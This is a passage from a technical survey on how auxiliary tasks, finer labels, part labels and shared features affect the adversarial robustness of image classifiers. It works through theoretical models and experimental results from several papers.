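| (11, 20) | Auxiliary task adds 10 to the first weight | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| (1, 40) | Auxiliary task doubles the second weight | 98.5% | 21.2% |
| (1, 0) | Minimising the worst-case loss | 84.1% | 75.8% |

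Doubling the second weight lowers robust accuracy by nearly seven points but clean accuracy by only 0.2, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would hardly notice the change. Adding 0.5 to the first weight raises robust accuracy by seven points and lowers clean accuracy by about 0.1.

At the minimum of the ordinary loss, g_main is zero, so a small shift in the weights has no first-order effect on that loss. The same shift does have a first-order effect on the worst-case loss, because g_robust is generally not zero there. If the ordinary loss has a single smooth minimum, a lightly weighted auxiliary task moves the weights by an amount proportional to *a*. The ordinary loss then rises in proportion to *a*², while the worst-case loss rises or falls in proportion to *a*. An auxiliary task can therefore change robustness noticeably with little change in clean accuracy. A larger shift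 can reduce clean accuracy much more, as with weights (11, 20), where it falls by 7.7 points.

The weight of 20 on feature 2 comes from dividing by its small variance. Ilyas and colleagues analysed robust training on Gaussian data under an L2 attacker and found that the learned covariance moves closer to the identity matrix as the attacker's budget grows, so the classifier increasingly treats all features as equally noisy. With an identity covariance, the weights in this example would be (1, 0.2), giving 85.1% clean accuracy and 75.2% accuracy under the L-infinity attack. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as enforcing a prior over features. An auxiliary loss can be seen as doing the same, but its prior isn't tied to the attacker's budget.

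The last row of the table needs a qualification, because adversarial training may never reach the exact minimum of the worst-case loss. Tsipras and colleagues proved for Gaussian features that minimising this loss for a linear classifier puts zero weight on every feature whose mean is within the budget. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, extends the result to a wider class of data. It also shows that training may never reach this solution if each round fully optimises the attack against the current classifier and then fully retrains the classifier on the attacked data. In the two-feature example, the attack on (1, 20) gives feature 2 a mean of −0.1y, and a classifier retrained on that data gives it a weight of −10. The next attack shifts feature 2 the other way, to a mean of 0.5y, and the next classifier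 gives it a weight of 50. The weight then alternates between −10 and 50 indefinitely. In the paper's experiment on synthetic data with many non-robust features, a linear model trained this way reached perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Practical adversarial training takes small steps instead of retraining fully each round, so it need not oscillate this badly.

### When the main head can undo the shift

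The example assumes that the auxiliary task changes the main classifier's weights directly. In a network with a shared encoder, the auxiliary task acts through the encoder instead. Suppose the auxiliary task makes the encoder's response to feature 2 twice as strong. The main head can then restore the original classifier by halving its weight on that response. The auxiliary bias lasts only if something stops the main head from compensating.

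One such obstacle is a narrow encoder. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) studied k linear regression tasks that share an encoder with r outputs. If r is at least k, the encoder can compute each task's best solution as a separate output, which that task's head can then use. Each task then gets the same model as if it were trained alone, and nothing transfers between tasks. The same holds for networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) if the shared encoder is as wide as all the single-task networks combined.

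When a shared encoder has fewer outputs than tasks, its solution is generally a compromise between them. Suppose two tasks share an encoder with one output, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. Each task's ideal solution is a direction in the input space, given by the unit vectors θ_main and θ_aux. The shared direction is then the leading eigenvector of θ_main θ_mainᵀ + a·θ_aux θ_auxᵀ, where *a* is the weight on the auxiliary loss. If the ideals are 45° apart and the losses have equal weight, the shared direction is 22.5° from each. If *a* is 0.1, it is only about 2.9° from the main task's ideal. If the ideals are perpendicular, the shared direction is the main task's ideal when *a* is below 1 and the auxiliary task's ideal when *a* is above 1.

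Wu and colleagues also show that tasks with similar ideal solutions do not always help each other. They gave two regression tasks nearly the same solution, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but made the inputs vary most in different directions. With few auxiliary examples, the auxiliary task made the main one worse, and it helped only as they added more. The auxiliary data give little information about directions in which the auxiliary inputs barely vary, and the main task may depend on those directions. This matters when the auxiliary task has its own images.

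In experiments on six text-classification tasks, the best shared network was 100 units wide, while the best single-task networks had 1,205 units in total. Average accuracy was 85.1% with the shared network and 82.6% with separate networks, but accuracy at classifying question types fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. So a narrow shared encoder can raise average accuracy while harming one task, and the average would hide the harm even if that task were the main one.

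*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) uses information theory to generalise the point about width, treating the shared encoder as a channel that can carry a limited amount of information about the input. The total predictive information the encoder can supply across all tasks is at most its capacity plus the redundancy among the labels. Related tasks can reuse the same information, but weakly related ones compete for capacity, and the paper concludes that this makes negative transfer unavoidable. However, a limit on the total doesn't determine which task gets worse. If the auxiliary loss has a small weight, most of the harm may fall on the auxiliary task, and if the encoder has spare capacity, neither task has to get worse.

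Auxiliary tasks may still affect image classifiers, although these results might suggest otherwise because the encoders are usually far wider than the number of tasks. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) reports that as networks grew, interference between tasks fell, while beneficial transfer kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts.

This is because Wu and colleagues' result concerns how well the network fits its training data. If the main data determine a unique solution, a wide encoder removes the auxiliary bias. If many solutions fit equally well, as is normal for large networks, the auxiliary task can influence which one training reaches. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) works out how this happens when training is biased toward small weights.

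Their simplest network gives each input feature its own hidden unit. Let w be the weight into that unit, and let v_main and v_aux be the weights from it to the two heads. The main task's overall coefficient for the feature is β_main = w·v_main, and the auxiliary task's is β_aux = w·v_aux. The sum of squared weights for this feature is then w² + (β_main² + β_aux²)/w², and choosing the best w reduces it to:

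cost of a feature = 2 × √( β_main² + β_aux² )

If the auxiliary task doesn't use a feature, using it in the main task with a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty. If the auxiliary task already uses the feature with a coefficient of 3, the increase is 2 × (√10 − 3), or about 0.32. This is roughly six times smaller because the encoder already computes the feature. The increase doesn't depend on the encoder's width.

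This lower penalty can reduce robustness without changing how well the classifier fits the main task. Suppose, in a noise-free variant of the earlier example, that feature 1 always equals y and feature 2 always equals 0.2y. To give a score of exactly y, the main task's coefficients must satisfy β₁ + 0.2β₂ = 1. When the main task is trained alone, the lowest-penalty solution is (1, 0), and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can reduce the score's margin from 1 to 0.7. Now add an auxiliary task that uses only feature 2, with a coefficient of 10. The lowest-penalty main solution becomes about (0.59, 2.04). It still fits the data perfectly, but the same attacker can now reduce the margin to 0.21. A budget of 0.4 is enough to flip this solution's prediction, while flipping the original's takes a budget of more than 1.

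Lippl and Lindsey did not study attacks, so the link between lightly penalized features and robustness is an inference from their formula. They also assume that gradient descent approximately prefers small weights, but the formula is relevant either way because weight decay, a common technique, explicitly penalizes large weights. In ReLU networks, their penalty is reduced only for hidden features that both tasks use in identical form. When they gave the two tasks features with a cosine similarity of 0.9, joint training beat single-task training only when the main task had few examples. An auxiliary task that relies on *nearly* the same robust patterns as the main task might therefore help less than expected.

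Lippl and Lindsey used two random classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the main task and the other 98 as the auxiliary task. Joint training let a convolutional network learn the main task from fewer examples, but it didn't help a vision transformer do so. The benefit evidently also depends on the architecture, in a way their theory of shallow networks doesn't explain.

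### Adversarial training on both tasks

Lee and Lee analyse what happens when both tasks train on attacked inputs. Their model starts from the shared encoder's features rather than from images. The main task's features follow the model of Tsipras and colleagues, except that the robust feature, z₁, is normally distributed around y. The other d features are weak and non-robust, each with mean ηy and variance 1.

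The auxiliary task has the same kinds of features, but every mean is multiplied by |γ|. Its label is y if γ is positive and −y if γ is negative. Lee and Lee call γ the correlation between the tasks. At γ = 1, the non-robust features of the two tasks have the same distribution and relation to the label. At γ = −1, the auxiliary labels are swapped, and at γ = 0, the auxiliary features carry no information about the label.

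The main head gives z₁ a weight of 0 and each non-robust feature a weight of 1/d, as in the accurate but fragile classifier of Tsipras and colleagues. The auxiliary head uses the same weights multiplied by γ. The analysis keeps both sets of weights fixed, so the theorems describe the training signal that reaches the encoder under these weights.

In Lemma 2, the attacker can move each feature by λ, which is larger than η but smaller than 1. Since the head ignores z₁, the attack leaves the mean of z₁ at y. Each non-robust feature ends up with mean (η − λ)y, which is −0.04y for the earlier example's values of η = 0.04 and λ = 0.08. Lee and Lee assume that an attack on the image can shift the features this way; they do not derive the shift from an encoder.

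By Theorem 1, the two losses have equal expected gradients with respect to a non-robust feature whenever |γ| = 1. For the logistic loss, this gradient is the head's weight times the difference between the predicted probability and the target. With y = 1 and the numbers above, the non-robust features average −0.04 under attack, so the main head gives the right class a probability of about 0.49. The target is 1, and the gradient is −0.51/d. If γ = 1, the auxiliary calculation is identical. If γ = −1, the auxiliary head gives its positive class a probability of 0.51, the target is 0 and the head's weight is −1/d, so the gradient is again −0.51/d.

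For y = 1, the attacked feature and its gradient are both negative, so gradient descent moves the feature up towards zero. Lee and Lee interpret this as training the encoder to rely less on non-robust features, and they describe the auxiliary data as amplifying the main data for this purpose.

This depends on the attack. On unaltered inputs, the non-robust feature has a mean of +0.04 for y = 1, but its gradient is still negative, at −0.49/d, so gradient descent moves the feature further from zero and makes it stronger. In this model, the same auxiliary task suppresses non-robust features under adversarial training but reinforces them under ordinary training. An auxiliary dataset that helps adversarial training therefore may not make an ordinarily trained network more robust.

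The gradients could hardly differ when |γ| = 1, because the non-robust features then have the same distribution in both tasks apart from the names of the classes, and the heads match in the same way. The theorem therefore shows only that an auxiliary example is as useful as a main example for suppressing non-robust features if the two datasets share those features completely. The model assumes that real datasets share them, and Lee and Lee support this assumption with earlier experiments in which perturbations transferred between image collections.

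Equal gradients with respect to the features also don't imply equal parameter gradients. Back-propagation computes the parameter gradient by multiplying the feature gradient by the derivative of the features with respect to the encoder's weights, and that derivative depends on the image. A photograph of a street sign and a photograph of an animal may produce the same feature gradient but change different weights. The theorem also gives no bound on robust accuracy after training.

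For weakly correlated tasks, with |γ| below 1, the appendix proves only that the auxiliary gradient has the same sign as the main one. The auxiliary gradient shrinks as γ approaches zero. With γ = 0.2 and the same η and λ, it is about −0.10/d, roughly a fifth of the main task's gradient.

In this model, an auxiliary task may be useless, but its effect on non-robust features is never harmful. Lee and Lee acknowledge that this is because all the features are common to both tasks, so the model cannot describe negative transfer from features that only the auxiliary task uses. The single coefficient γ also restricts the model by making robust and non-robust features equally relevant to the auxiliary task. The harmful cases in the two-feature example arise when an auxiliary task favours one kind of feature over the other, so modelling them would require a separate coefficient for each kind.

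### Why random labels can still help

An auxiliary dataset may share non-robust features with the main dataset but have robust features that are irrelevant to the main task. For example, learning the shape of a street sign doesn't help a classifier recognise a frog. Lee and Lee want to suppress non-robust features without teaching the encoder irrelevant robust ones. Theorems 2 and 3 suggest that replacing the auxiliary labels with random ones would achieve this.

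Let q be a random label, +1 or −1, independent of the image, and take γ = 1. The attacker moves every non-robust feature by −λq to make the auxiliary head mispredict q. Since λ is larger than η, this shift outweighs the feature's original mean, and the attacked feature has the sign of −q. The gradient also has the sign of −q, because the head has to move back towards q. According to Theorem 2, the feature and its gradient therefore have the same sign whichever value q takes, so each descent step shrinks the feature.

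Theorem 3 covers the robust feature, this time with a positive weight in the head. The attack is too small to change the feature's sign, so the feature keeps the sign of y. Its gradient has the sign of −q. Since q is independent of y, the two signs agree for half of the examples and disagree for the rest. The steps that weaken the feature cancel those that strengthen it, so on average the encoder learns nothing about it. The two theorems differ because the attacker can make a non-robust feature, but not a robust one, follow the random label.

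Lee and Lee state that the signs in Theorem 2 hold "with high probability", which is too strong for an individual feature. Each non-robust feature has variance 1, so with η = 0.04 and λ = 0.08, the attacked feature has the predicted sign only 52% of the time when q = y and 55% when q = −y. The claim does hold for the average of many non-robust features, which is much less noisy, so the suppression is an average effect over many features and examples.

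The cancellation in Theorem 3 also holds only on average. It is exact for an infinitely large batch, but Lee and Lee train with 128 auxiliary images at a time. The average of 128 random labels is typically about 0.09 away from zero, which puts some random pressure on the robust features at every step. To remove this pressure, they replace the random label with its expected value, which gives every class the same probability. They also pass the auxiliary images through the main head, so that training suppresses the non-robust features that head uses.

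With a uniform target, the attacker instead raises the loss by making the classifier more confident, so it pushes each non-robust feature further in its existing direction. The gradient then has the same sign as the feature, so gradient descent shrinks the feature, as it does with random labels.

But Lee and Lee's proof for uniform targets covers only the non-robust features. If the head gives z₁ a positive weight, the same calculation produces a gradient with the sign of y, which is also the sign of z₁. Descent therefore weakens the robust feature too, and nothing cancels, because the attacker no longer has a random label to follow. So uniform targets are safe only for images that lack the main task's robust features. The method partly ensures this by applying uniform targets only to auxiliary images that the main classifier doesn't confidently assign to any class. The remaining auxiliary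 images keep their own labels.

### Beyond linear classifiers

The two-feature example and Lee and Lee's heads are both linear. A linear classifier with a suitable loss has one best set of weights, so the order in which it learns the features doesn't affect the final result. Neural networks can have many solutions with near-zero training loss, so the order may matter.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025) studied this in a two-layer convolutional network. Each class has one robust feature and one non-robust feature, and every image patch contains one of the two plus noise. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like an elephant's trunk, while the non-robust feature is weak but appears in most patches, like a faint texture. Within its L-infinity budget, the attacker can replace the weak feature with that of another class but cannot remove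 the strong one.

This network can bring the ordinary loss equally close to zero with filters that match only the robust features or only the non-robust ones. It resists attack in the first case, but in the second an attack succeeds on almost every image. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't favor the robust solution over the non-robust one.

Li and Li prove that it nevertheless finds the non-robust one. Their activation function is cubic for small inputs, so near the start of training, a filter's match with a feature grows at a rate proportional to:

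(sum over patches of feature strength³) × (current match)²

In the simulation, one patch contains the robust feature at strength 2, which contributes 8. Fifteen patches contain the non-robust feature at strength 1, and together they contribute 15. Growth also accelerates as the match improves, so a modest advantage soon becomes large. Once the network can classify the training images correctly from the non-robust features, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so the robust features remain mostly unlearned. The resulting network is accurate on new images, but a perturbation designed without access to the network fools it almost every time.

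Adversarial training begins in the same way. The attack is a single gradient step, and it has little effect at first because the network's responses are small, so the non-robust match grows fastest. As this match grows, the attack gets stronger, until it cancels the non-robust feature and the match stops growing. The attack can't cancel the robust feature, whose match keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, the switch came at about epoch 150 of 1,000. Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

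Unlike the linear models, this result describes the order in which features are learned, but it makes several of the same simplifications. It assumes that the features are perpendicular and that each class has only one robust and one non-robust feature, and the proof does not cover deeper networks or multi-step attacks such as PGD. Li and Li also ran experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt the images from the internal features of an ordinary or an adversarially trained network, then tracked how well new networks classified each version during training. Each kind of training did better on images rebuilt from a network trained the same way. This agrees with the theory, but the test is partly circular, because one would expect a new ordinary network to recognise another ordinary network's features anyway. Those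 features are also not purely non-robust.

Their network has a single task and no auxiliary loss, so any implications for auxiliary training are conjecture. Still, the growth formula suggests when an auxiliary task could have the most influence. If we treat training as continuous and ignore noise, the time a feature takes to dominate is inversely proportional to its sum of cubed strengths times its initial match. The sums are 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the robust feature would dominate first if its initial match were more than 15/8, or about 1.9, times as large. An auxiliary task that gave the encoder this initial advantage could direct ordinary training to the robust solution. Since both solutions have near-zero loss, the main task would lose almost no clean accuracy, whereas in the linear example a large gain in robustness always reduced it. An auxiliary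 task that relied on the texture would instead increase the non-robust feature's advantage.

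## Finer labels and other richer targets: a proof and its tests

Li and Li's network failed under ordinary training because it learned a fragile feature instead of a robust one. A network can also fail when every available feature is robust, if it combines them badly. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that this happens in a network trained to separate two broad classes, but not when each example is labeled with its subclass instead.

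### Why coarse labels produce averaged features

In their model, inputs have d values and fall into k clusters. The cluster centres are vectors of length √d, all perpendicular to one another. About half the clusters form the positive class and the rest form the negative class. Each input is its cluster's centre plus random noise of variance 1 in every value. The noise is about as long as the centre, but it spreads over all d directions, so it hardly changes how strongly the input points towards any one centre.

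The network has one layer of ReLU units. Half of them add to the score and half subtract from it. The sign of the score gives the class. Gradient descent trains the units' weights and biases from very small random values. With high probability, the weights of every positive unit end up close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres. The same holds for the negative units and the negative centres. Li, Pan and colleagues call this feature averaging.

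No unit specialises because nothing in the training signal distinguishes one positive cluster from another. After the first step, every positive example activates every positive unit. The examples' margins then stay nearly equal, so each example changes the weights by nearly the same amount. Every positive cluster therefore adds about the same multiple of its centre to every positive unit.

The averaged network is almost perfectly accurate on clean data, but a small perturbation can make it misclassify an input. Suppose each class has k/2 clusters and the input lies at a positive centre, μ₁. Up to a constant, the network's score is the input's dot product with the sum of the positive centres, minus its dot product with the sum of the negative centres. This equals d, because μ₁·μ₁ = d and the dot product of μ₁ with every other centre is zero.

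The attacker now subtracts 1/k of every positive centre and adds 1/k of every negative centre. The first dot product falls by k/2 × d/k = d/2, and the second rises by d/2, so the score drops to zero. The perturbation consists of k perpendicular pieces, each of length (√d)/k, so its total length is √(d/k). For ten clusters and d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, this length is 17.5, less than a third of the centre's length of 55.4.

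A network can be much more robust if it gives each cluster its own unit, with a bias that keeps the unit at zero unless the input points strongly towards that cluster's centre. Many tiny changes then no longer add up, because each one is too small to activate a unit. With a suitable bias, an attacker has to move the input about halfway to a centre of the other class, a distance of √(d/2), or 39.2 in the example. No classifier can do better at both centres, because they are only √(2d) apart. The best possible radius is therefore of order √d, whereas the averaged network fails at a distance of order √(d/k).

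The theorem builds on earlier results that Li, Pan and colleagues describe. Vardi and colleagues (2022) and Frei and colleagues (2024) had proved, for similar data, that the solutions gradient descent approaches as training continues indefinitely are not robust, even though robust networks exist. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that those solutions are averages of the cluster centres. The new theorem proves a version of this conjecture with fixed output weights, and it covers a finite number of training steps.

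The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. It requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which would mean ten billion input values for ten clusters if the constant were 1. The researchers say these requirements may not be the tightest possible, and in their simulations averaging appeared with only 3,072 input values. It persisted with 50,000 training examples instead of 1,000, and with centres of unequal length. But it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights, so networks trained with a larger learning rate or larger initial weights may average less.

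### Training on the cluster labels

For the positive result, Li, Pan and colleagues keep the same data but label each example with its cluster. The network now has k outputs, each with a few ReLU units of its own, and a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. To classify an example as positive or negative, they add up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones.

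Gradient descent then makes each output's weights close to a multiple of its own cluster's centre. Under the cross-entropy loss, training on an example from cluster 1 raises the score for cluster 1 and lowers the other scores, so only cluster 1's units move towards μ₁. The resulting two-class classifier is almost perfectly accurate at perturbation radii of order √d, which is the largest possible radius up to a constant factor. Once the scores are large enough, the softmax makes one high score outweigh many slightly raised ones, which is the role the biases played in the hand-built network.

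Fitting the cluster labels doesn't guarantee this robustness. In Proposition 4.8, Li, Pan and colleagues construct a network whose weights for cluster j are μⱼ plus the sum of all centres in its class. At μ₁, the score for cluster 1 is 2d, the other positive clusters score d and the negative clusters score 0. The softmax gives cluster 1 almost all the probability, so the loss on the cluster labels is close to zero. But each score contains the class-wide sum, and an attack of order √(d/k) succeeds. The labels help only because gradient descent, starting from small weights, reaches the separated solution instead of this one.

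Robustness also depends on how the network combines separated features. Suppose a two-class score adds the positive clusters' outputs and subtracts the negative clusters' outputs, without a softmax or biases. An attacker can then raise all the negative outputs slightly, and the small increases add up again. The table gives the smallest successful L2 perturbation of an input at a cluster's centre, calculated from the formulas above with d = 3,072 and no noise.

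| Network | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged features | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Separate features, outputs added up | 22.6 | 7.8 |
| Proposition 4.8 network | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Separate features, largest output decides | 39.2 | 39.2 |

The second row is relevant to auxiliary training. In the theorem, the fine labels *replace* the coarse ones, and the fine outputs produce the final answer. In an auxiliary design, the fine labels would instead supply a second loss, and the developer would discard the head that predicts them after training. Even if the encoder contained perfectly separated features, a main head that only added them up would lose most of the benefit. To avoid this, the encoder's units would need biases that cut off small responses, or the main head would need a nonlinearity. The theorem doesn't establish that joint training would produce either.

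### Tests on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10

Li, Pan and colleagues first checked which features networks learn. They used synthetic data with ten clusters. After two-class training, each unit had nearly equal cosine similarity to all five cluster centres of its class, while after ten-class training, each unit had high similarity to only one centre. They saw the same contrast on CIFAR-10, using the average internal representation of each class as its centre. In that experiment, however, they trained only the last two layers, on top of a network already trained on CIFAR-10, so the result shows that the final layers can average features but not that the whole network does.

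To test robustness, they trained image networks from scratch without adversarial training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the coarse task was to tell odd digits from even ones. On CIFAR-10, it was to separate the first five classes from the last five. For each dataset, they trained one network on the two coarse labels and another on all ten classes. They then used PGD to attack both networks on the two-class task at a range of L2 budgets. As the budget grew, the ten-class network kept higher accuracy than the two-class network on both datasets and on the synthetic data.

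The direction of this result supports the theory, but the test doesn't reproduce the theorem's classifier. To get a two-class answer from the ten-class network, the researchers added the five positive outputs and subtracted the five negative ones, rather than doing this with probabilities. In the idealised model, that rule belongs to the second row of the table, where separation raises the radius only from 17.5 to 22.6. Deep networks may behave differently, so the gain on photographs could have another cause. Dividing each coarse class into five random subclasses would help test this, because the network would have just as many labels but no meaningful subclasses to separate.

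They also compared fine labels with adversarial training on the synthetic data. Adversarial training on the two coarse labels made the features more separate and the network much more robust, but training on fine labels without any attacks did slightly better on both. Adversarial training worked best with an L2 radius of 40, close to the theoretical limit of 39.2. Here it seems to find the same kind of solution as fine-label training, using only the coarse labels.

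### Labels for the parts of objects

Another way to enrich the target is to label the parts of an object, such as an animal's head, body and feet. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) built a classifier with two stages. The first assigns every pixel to a part or to the background. The second, which is very small, predicts the class from this map alone, either shrunk to a 4 × 4 grid or summarised as one box per part. The training loss is a weighted sum of the classification and part losses. The classifier still uses the part output after training, unlike the output of an ordinary auxiliary head.

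They trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255 in L-infinity and tested with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. The attacks during training targeted only the classification loss. To separate the effect of the part labels from that of the two-stage design, they also trained the same networks without the part loss. These are the results on Part-ImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled parts:

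| Network | Part labels | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (standard classifier) | No | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Two-stage, 4 × 4 grid | No | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Two-stage, 4 × 4 grid | Yes | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Two-stage, boxes | No | 78.1% | 39.9% |
| Two-stage, boxes | Yes | 86.5% | 39.2% |

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the part labels. That is true of clean accuracy, which rose by more than eight points when they added the labels. Robust accuracy didn't rise, and its small gain over ResNet-50 appeared even without the labels. Among the images that the grid network classified correctly, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from 51% to 46% with the labels.

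How they chose the networks partly explains this. They tried nine weights for the part loss and reported a network whose robust accuracy was comparable to the baseline's, so any advantage was likely to show up as clean accuracy. They then matched the networks on clean accuracy using TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting that trades clean accuracy against robustness. At about 91% clean accuracy on Part-ImageNet, the standard network had 7.7% robust accuracy, the grid network 19.8% and the box network 24.1%. Part-based training clearly gives a better trade-off, but this second comparison changes both the labels and the architecture.

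Sitawarin and colleagues also designed attacks on the first stage, because the part map is an obvious target. Some of these beat ordinary PGD, but none beat AutoAttack. Successful attacks usually changed the network's labels for the parts but left their outlines intact. They suspect that the network relies on part shapes, which are harder to manipulate than texture. In a separate test without adversarial training, the part-based networks reached about 45% accuracy on images with altered textures, compared with 40.6% for the standard network.

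*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2024 conference paper and tests part labels as a true auxiliary task. Annotators outlined the parts in 100 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A segmentation network trained on these outlines then labelled the parts in the remaining roughly 1.2 million training images. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predicted part maps from three of its internal stages, at three resolutions. The researchers removed these layers after training.

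All the networks had the same adversarial training, with a budget of 4/255 and two PGD steps against the classification loss. The test used AutoAttack on 10,000 images.

| Part labels used in training | Unaltered images | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| One resolution | 67.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| Two resolutions | 67.6% | 37.1% | 11.7% |
| Three resolutions, no links between stages | 67.4% | 36.9% | 11.7% |
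| Three resolutions, linked (full method) | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Full method, hand-made labels only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |

The full method gained one percentage point at both budgets. Accuracy rose more, from 21.6% to 24.3%, against an L2 attack that neither network had trained on. With 10,000 images, an accuracy near 39% has a sampling error of about one point either way, although testing both networks on the same images would make the comparison more precise.

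Li, Liu and colleagues present the less successful versions as evidence that every component of the full method contributes. But the three simpler versions had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than the network trained without part labels. The drop in robust accuracy from 12.6% to 8.8% is much too large to be sampling error. The same auxiliary task can therefore help or harm robustness depending on where its head connects to the encoder, and the harm does not show up in clean accuracy. Using only the hand-made labels did the most damage, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overfitting on the small share of images that had them.

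They also replaced the part maps with outlines of whole objects. Robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 39.1% to 37.3%, below the 38.1% of the network without extra labels, so on this measure the finer target was better. Li, Pan and colleagues cite the part-label studies as consistent with their theory, but part labels only loosely resemble cluster labels. Part labels divide an image into regions and give the network the object's location, whereas cluster labels divide a class into groups of images.

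### Recordings from monkey visual cortex

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), cited in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024), used brain recordings from macaques as the richer target. They aligned networks' internal representations with activity recorded in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. They reported that this made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks and made their behaviour more like people's.

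Neural recordings don't identify the features they encode, so even a clear gain in robustness wouldn't show what caused it. The cells may respond to robust patterns that training on class labels doesn't reward, or any complicated extra target may constrain the encoder in a useful way. The natural control is Caruana's shuffle, which here would mean pairing the recordings with the wrong images.

Networks can become robust without becoming more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex and an earlier visual area, V4. The robust networks were no more similar to the recordings than ordinary networks were, and they had also become much less similar to the ordinary networks. This doesn't contradict Dapello and colleagues,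 since brain-like features could be one of several routes to robustness, but it makes it less likely that adversarial training and neural recordings favour the same features.

### Features shared between classes

Feature averaging suggests that a robust network should keep the features of different clusters apart. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, seem to find the opposite, that adversarially trained networks are most robust when their classes share features, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks.

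Their measure uses the last layer, where each class's score is a weighted sum of the values in the representation. For each class, they average each term of that sum over attacked test images of the class, which gives one list of averages per class. If the same terms are large for two classes, the cosine between their lists is high. The sharing score is the sum of all positive cosines between different classes. Its maximum is 90 for CIFAR-10's ten classes, because each of the 45 pairs counts twice.

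During adversarial training at 8/255, the sharing score rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at epoch 108, then fell to 9.0 by epoch 200. Over the same epochs, robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to its peak of 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. This late decline in robust accuracy, called robust overfitting, occurs on new images while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The sharing score also fell on two larger sets of classes, in L2 training and in a small vision transformer.

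Wei and colleagues argue that losing shared features causes the decline. Standard labels give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A wheel in a picture of a truck also raises the score for "automobile", so once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels. But the evidence is only a correlation between feature sharing and robustness, and overfitting could lower both. The correlation is also imperfect, since the network had a higher sharing score at epoch 10 than at epoch 200 but was less robust.

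A small model shows how shared features could help and still disappear. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the other two. When a feature is present, it has mean μ and standard deviation σ; otherwise it is zero. The classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to its shared ones, and the attacker can move every feature by up to ε.

When the classifier compares class 1 with class 2, the feature common to both cancels out. The feature that class 1 shares with class 3 still helps, because class 2 lacks it. Wei and colleagues prove that raising w₂ from 0 to w₁ makes the correct class more likely to score higher than any given wrong class under attack. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the probability rises from 66% to 71%.

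Adversarial training nevertheless sets w₂ to zero when ε is above a threshold. The training loss compares the correct class with whichever rival scores higher, so of each example's two shared features, only the weaker one affects the loss. The threshold derived from this loss is (μ − σ/√π)/2, or about 0.36 here. At ε = 0.4, training therefore discards features that would have improved robust accuracy. The model contains no non-robust features, so this result applies only to the choice among robust ones.

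The two theories disagree less than they appear to, because they describe different kinds of sharing. In feature averaging, one unit combines features that never occur together. An input from cluster 1 contains almost nothing of μ₂, so a unit's response to μ₂ adds no evidence about that input but gives the attacker another way to change the score. A wheel, by contrast, appears in pictures of both automobiles and trucks, so it provides evidence that the attacker has to overcome.

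The sharing score cannot detect feature averaging either. In the cluster-label networks of Li, Pan and colleagues, every output has its own units, so the score is zero for both the robust network and the fragile one in Proposition 4.8.

Finer labels could conflict with the coarse task when subclasses share robust features. If the only label is "vehicle", wheels are good evidence for the right answer. Splitting the class into automobiles and trucks makes wheels evidence for the wrong subclass too. If Wei and colleagues are right, long adversarial training on these finer labels would suppress a robust feature that the coarse task needs. Soft labels, which give related classes some of the probability, might avoid this. When Wei and colleagues trained a network to match another network's probabilities as well as the usual labels, its sharing score hardly fell between the most robust point and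 the end of training.

The experiments of Li, Pan and colleagues don't test this case. Their clusters are perpendicular, so they share no features. Their CIFAR-10 task puts automobiles in one coarse class and trucks in the other, and also separates cats from dogs, so wheels are no better evidence for the coarse label than for the fine one. Grouping vehicles against animals would be a fairer test of coarse labels, especially under adversarial training.

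## Experiments on vision models trained for several tasks

Part and subclass labels describe the same objects as the main label. Researchers have also paired tasks that have less in common, such as naming the object at each pixel and estimating how far away it is. The experiments below use ordinary training, so a gain in measured robustness must come from the auxiliary task, extra data that comes with it, or a weakness in the attack.

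Few of the main tasks classify whole images, so researchers replace robust accuracy with other scores. For segmentation, they use intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labels assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mean over all classes (mIoU) is 100% for a perfect result. For depth and most other tasks, they use the average error, so lower is better.

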